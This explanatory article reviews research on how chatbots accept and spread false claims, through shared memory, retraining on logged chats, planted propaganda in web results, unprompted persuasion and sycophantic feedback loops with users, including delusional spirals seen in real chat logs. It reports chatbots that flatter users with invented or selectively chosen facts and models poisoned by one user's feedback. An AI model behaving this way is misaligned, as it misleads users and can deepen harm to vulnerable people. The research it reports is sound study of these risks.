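Here *s* is the probability that the model accepts the claim, and *c* is the probability that the software then carries it into the chats of *n* other users. The chatbot repeats the claim to each of them with probability *r*, and each user who reads it comes to believe it with probability *p*. Only *s* and *p* correspond to the two traits.

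With invented values of 0.3, 0.5, 200, 0.5 and 0.1, K is 1.5. If each new believer then argued for the claim in their own chat, the claim would keep spreading like an epidemic. But if the software never reuses what users say, *c* and K are both zero, however susceptible the model is.

Stored memory can raise *c* above zero. Software usually doesn't share one user's saved notes with others, but *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) presents a system that shares memories between users so that agents can apply experience from one person's tasks to another's. The system keeps personal preferences separate from the shared experience.

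Sharing information between users can do harm even when everyone means well. One member of a team might tell an assistant to leave refunds out of the sales figures, and the assistant might then also leave them out of a colleague's report that should include them. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that serve several users. When the agents shared stored information unfiltered, one user's harmless input spoiled another's results at rates of 57–71%. Shared documents can also pass claims between users, since one person's agent can write a file that another's reads. The Mount Sinai study, which used false hospital notes, showed how readily models accept what a document says.

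*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports that all 20 models tested carried planted information from one session to another at least some of the time. The models tended to correct false facts that conflicted with their training, but preferences and personas persisted. A false claim about last week's news might persist too, because nothing in a model's training would contradict it.

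Later training could spread a claim to everyone who uses the next version of a model. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) describes a way to train a model on logged chats, using each user's next message as feedback on the previous answer. The method is meant to limit each change to the tasks where the feedback applies, but according to the paper, some messages give no reliable basis for a lasting change. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that feedback from a single user could make small open models repeat false claims to other users after retraining.

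### Planted false news

Outsiders can study the web route without access to a company's systems by asking chatbots about false stories already in circulation. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a July 2026 test of six popular chatbots with web access, run with NewsGuard, which rates news sources. The researchers chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies, and wrote one neutral and one leading question about each. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, when in fact Russia had shelled it.

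The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Some of the other answers were muddled. Meta AI, for instance, repeated a false report about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

A chatbot's effect on beliefs depends on what its users would otherwise have read. NPR found that chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. Switching from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore reduce a person's exposure to planted news. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links below them. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions, and users cannot turn them off.

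NewsGuard's own audits have given less stable results. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that leading chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. But the rate a month earlier was only 20%, according to *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28% for January 2026. That audit used ten claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeated would have added ten percentage points.

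Product changes also make the trend hard to interpret. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that between the two August audits, companies gave chatbots web access and had them decline fewer questions. Both changes improved some answers but spread more misinformation in others. Part of the rise may therefore reflect fewer refusals rather than greater susceptibility.

Like the acceptance rates in the Mount Sinai study, repetition rates don't isolate susceptibility, because they also depend on which pages the software retrieves. In the NPR test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Anthropic's Claude failed to debunk a story. Those sources may have misled Claude, or they may have been most common on subjects with little reliable coverage. Morgan Wack, a researcher whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable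 sources are common and reliable ones are scarce.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In most experiments on persuasiveness, researchers tell the model to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasion in models' answers to ordinary requests for information and advice. They took questions from 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations, and simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Another model played the user in 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional. For comparison, they instructed a model to be persuasive in some conversations.

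Without such instructions, 7,654 of the 7,657 model replies contained at least one of 40 persuasive techniques. Models appealed to logic in 69% of replies and used framing, which presents information in a way that favors one view, in 34%. Among popular human replies to the same Reddit posts, 63% contained at least one technique and 23% appealed to logic. The models' replies varied little with the user's style but did vary with the subject. Models offered encouragement in 53% of replies about mental health, compared with 20% overall.

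The audit's list of techniques is broad enough that almost any answer with reasons in it counts as persuasion, including good advice, and its figures don't show that the models changed anyone's mind. The audit is more useful for showing how models' behavior changes when someone tells them to persuade. Framing became 18 percentage points more common, while prompts for the user to reflect fell from about 21% of replies to 4%. A model's persuasiveness score under such instructions may therefore be a poor measure of its effect in everyday use.

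### When a person sees a model give in

A model's susceptibility can affect people directly if they see the model being persuaded. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested this with 480 people in Japan. A GPT-4.1 persuader encouraged each participant to eat more regular or balanced meals. In three of the four groups, a second GPT-4.1 agent called Yuu joined as a fellow listener. Yuu raised doubts at first, then either agreed in the third of five turns or resisted to the end. In two groups, Yuu also chatted with the participant beforehand.

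Participants rated their eating habits before the conversation and their intentions afterward, on a scale from 1 to 5. The reported differences between groups imply these results:

| Yuu's behavior | Attitude change compared with having no Yuu (points) |
|---|---|
| Chatted first, then agreed | +0.27 |
| Agreed without chatting first | −0.16 |
| Chatted first, then held out | −0.36 |

Only the last difference from the group without Yuu was statistically significant. Participants changed 0.63 points more when Yuu agreed after a chat than when Yuu held out after one. But the experiment gives no clear evidence that adding a listener who agrees works better than leaving the persuader alone with the participant. Participants reported a sharp rise in acceptance when Yuu agreed, but Yuu's earlier doubts seem to have held their acceptance down, so some of the rise may only have reversed that effect.

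The researchers scripted Yuu's behavior, so they did not measure a model's susceptibility. Still, the results suggest that when an assistant in a group chat gives in to one member's argument, it could remove an objection that might have kept the others from agreeing. Its susceptibility would then make that member more persuasive, even if the assistant never argued for the claim.

### The loop between user and chatbot

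In a private chat, the user and the chatbot can each strengthen the other's position. Suppose that each point of increase in the user's belief raises the chatbot's agreement by *s* points, and each point of agreement raises the user's belief by *p* points. An initial one-point increase in the user's belief then grows to 1/(1 − sp) points. The total is about 1.7 points when *s* is 0.8 and *p* is 0.5, and about 5.3 when both are 0.9. The two traits are useful here because their product determines the total increase, and a low value of either one keeps it small.

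Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested the steps of such a loop separately. They briefly showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. After training on those answers, an image-recognition program answered "sad" 65% of the time.

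Another 50 people then judged new sets of faces, seeing the program's answer after giving their own. They answered "sad" 50% of the time before seeing any of the program's answers and 61% of the time by the final block of trials. There was no such increase when people saw other people's answers instead.

Participants could also revise an answer after seeing their partner's. How often they did so when the partner disagreed depended largely on what the researchers had told them about the partner:

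| Actual source of the answers | Participants told it was AI | Participants told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 33% | 17% |
| People | 32% | 11% |

A model's persuasiveness therefore depends partly on how it is labeled. The same model could have more influence in a product that presents it as an expert AI than in one that presents it as a person.

The program was not a chatbot and did not respond to the people it influenced, so the experiment tested a chain of influence rather than a complete loop. In a related moving-dots task, people thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had equal effects. Asking users whether a chatbot has influenced them is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their beliefs.

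Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a feedback loop between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user. The user starts undecided between a true and a false view. In each of 100 rounds, she states one of them, with probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot then looks at two new facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth. An impartial reply reports one fact at random. A sycophantic reply supports whatever the user just said, using an invented fact if necessary. The user treats every reply as impartial and updates her belief accordingly.

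Each reply multiplies or divides the user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). She becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood once replies supporting it outnumber the others by 12. This happens in fewer than 1% of conversations with an impartial chatbot. In the simulations, it happened in half of the conversations when every reply was sycophantic. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the risk was clearly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

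Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the risk but did not remove it. When the user states the false view, at least one of the two facts supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), and a fully sycophantic chatbot will report that fact. When she states the true view, at least one fact supports it 84% of the time. If her confidence in the truth falls below about 29%, she will on average hear more true facts that support the falsehood than facts that support the truth.

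Warning the user also helped, but the risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot when 10–50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher rates, the user noticed the pattern and discounted the chatbot's replies. Selectively presented facts harmed a warned user more than fabrications did, probably because they are harder to detect.

The simulated user considers one question and has no other source of information, so the percentages are not forecasts for real people. But an experiment with people in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) supports the point about selected truths. Participants tried to discover a hidden rule from a chatbot's examples. When the examples were valid but fitted the participants' guesses, fewer people discovered the rule and confidence rose. Among the 105 people who used a GPT model with its default behavior, confidence rose by an average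 of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds.

### What real chat logs show

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied how users and chatbots influence each other, using 390,447 messages from the conversations of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They used software to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, then estimated how earlier messages from each side changed the odds that a later message would endorse one. A statistical model in which influence ran both ways fitted the data much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot.

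| Path of influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User's earlier messages to user's later ones | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

Users strongly influenced the chatbot, but their influence faded within a turn or two. Over a whole conversation, the chatbot's own earlier messages had the most influence. A standard susceptibility test would not detect this, because it measures how far a user moves a model, not whether the model recovers afterward. Two models that give in equally often could pose very different risks if one corrects itself in the next reply and the other builds on its mistake for an hour.

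The data cannot prove that the chatbots made anyone's delusions worse. A user's declining mental health could lead to more delusional messages from both the user and the chatbot, and the sample includes only people who had already come to harm. The labels were also imperfect. When the software marked a user's message as delusional, the majority of human raters agreed about two-thirds of the time.

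*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbot messages in the same 19 people's chats. The study had no comparison group of ordinary users, so we can't tell whether these chatbots were more sycophantic than usual.

### Measuring both traits in use

A company could estimate both traits for a deployed chatbot by randomizing twice. It would first assign users to one of two versions of the model. When a user asked about a chosen subject, the software would then randomly include or omit a particular page from the search results. Researchers would record whether the answer repeated the page's claim, and survey the users about the claim a week later. The results might look like this invented example:

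| | Without the page | With the page |
|---|---|---|
| Version A repeats the claim | 10% | 40% |
| Version A's users later believe it | 20% | 26% |
| Version B repeats the claim | 10% | 20% |
| Version B's users later believe it | 20% | 24% |

The page makes version A repeat the claim 30 percentage points more often and version B 10 points more often, so A is more susceptible. Belief in the claim rises by 6 points among A's users and 4 points among B's. Dividing the rise in belief by the rise in repetition gives 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so B is twice as persuasive each time it repeats the claim. Surveying only the users would have shown just that A did slightly more damage.

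The division assumes that the page affects users only through the chatbot's answer. If some users click the link and read the page, the estimate will be too high, so researchers would need to record clicks or hide the link.

Because users choose their own topics, such an experiment would have to be very large. Detecting a rise in belief from 20% to 26% takes about 770 people with the page and 770 without it. If one user in 1,000 asks about the subject during the study, the company would need about 770,000 users in each group. Researchers could limit the analysis to people who asked, provided they counted each person at the first question, before the model's answer could affect who stayed in the conversation.

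Field studies need a comparison group as much as laboratory experiments do. *Bloom* (2025) compared versions of an exercise app with and without a language model. Users' average score for how adequate they considered their own physical activity rose by 1.21 points with the model and 0.76 points without it.

Shared memory creates another problem, because a claim shown to one user could reach someone in the comparison group. Researchers could randomize whole teams instead, each with its own memory. If they exposed only some members of a team, they could measure how far the claim spread between users by tracking changes in the other members' beliefs. To test the training route, a company would have to train two versions of the next model, one with the logged chats and one without.

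### Consent, privacy and choice

Deliberately showing real users false medical or political claims would be unethical. Mehta and colleagues ruled out an experiment on delusions for the same reason. A company could instead randomize which users' chatbots receive an accurate correction, or test a filter on misleading pages that the chatbots' searches already return. Both designs would show how a change in the model's sources affects its answers and users' beliefs. The correction experiment, however, would measure the model's openness to good evidence, which may differ considerably from its susceptibility to misleading claims.

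Consent is harder when one person's chat can affect another's, as with a shared memory, because both people have an interest in the decision. Many users may not know what they are agreeing to. In interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), ten people understood that their messages could become training data, but two of them thought this would produce a personal model that nobody else used. Another eight believed that the system used their messages only to judge how satisfied they were with its answers.

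Researchers can limit how much private text they see. Mehta and colleagues obtained consent from everyone whose chats they studied and used software to remove names and other identifying details. Their statistical model needs only a yes-or-no label for each message, so they planned to release the labels without the text. A company could label chats automatically and give researchers only the labels, although someone would still have to read a sample to check them.

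People also choose which chatbot to use, and a chatbot may attract people who already hold false beliefs, so comparing the users of different products would repeat the problem of homophily. Randomly assigning users to versions of one product avoids this at the start, but dropouts can still bias the results, so researchers should follow up with everyone they assigned.

Which users leave may depend on the two traits. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 study in *Science* which found that sycophantic answers increased people's trust in a model, their preference for it and their dependence on it. A model that is easily persuaded could therefore gain more users and have longer conversations. Its susceptibility would then increase its reach by giving it more chances to persuade people, even if it were no more persuasive each time.
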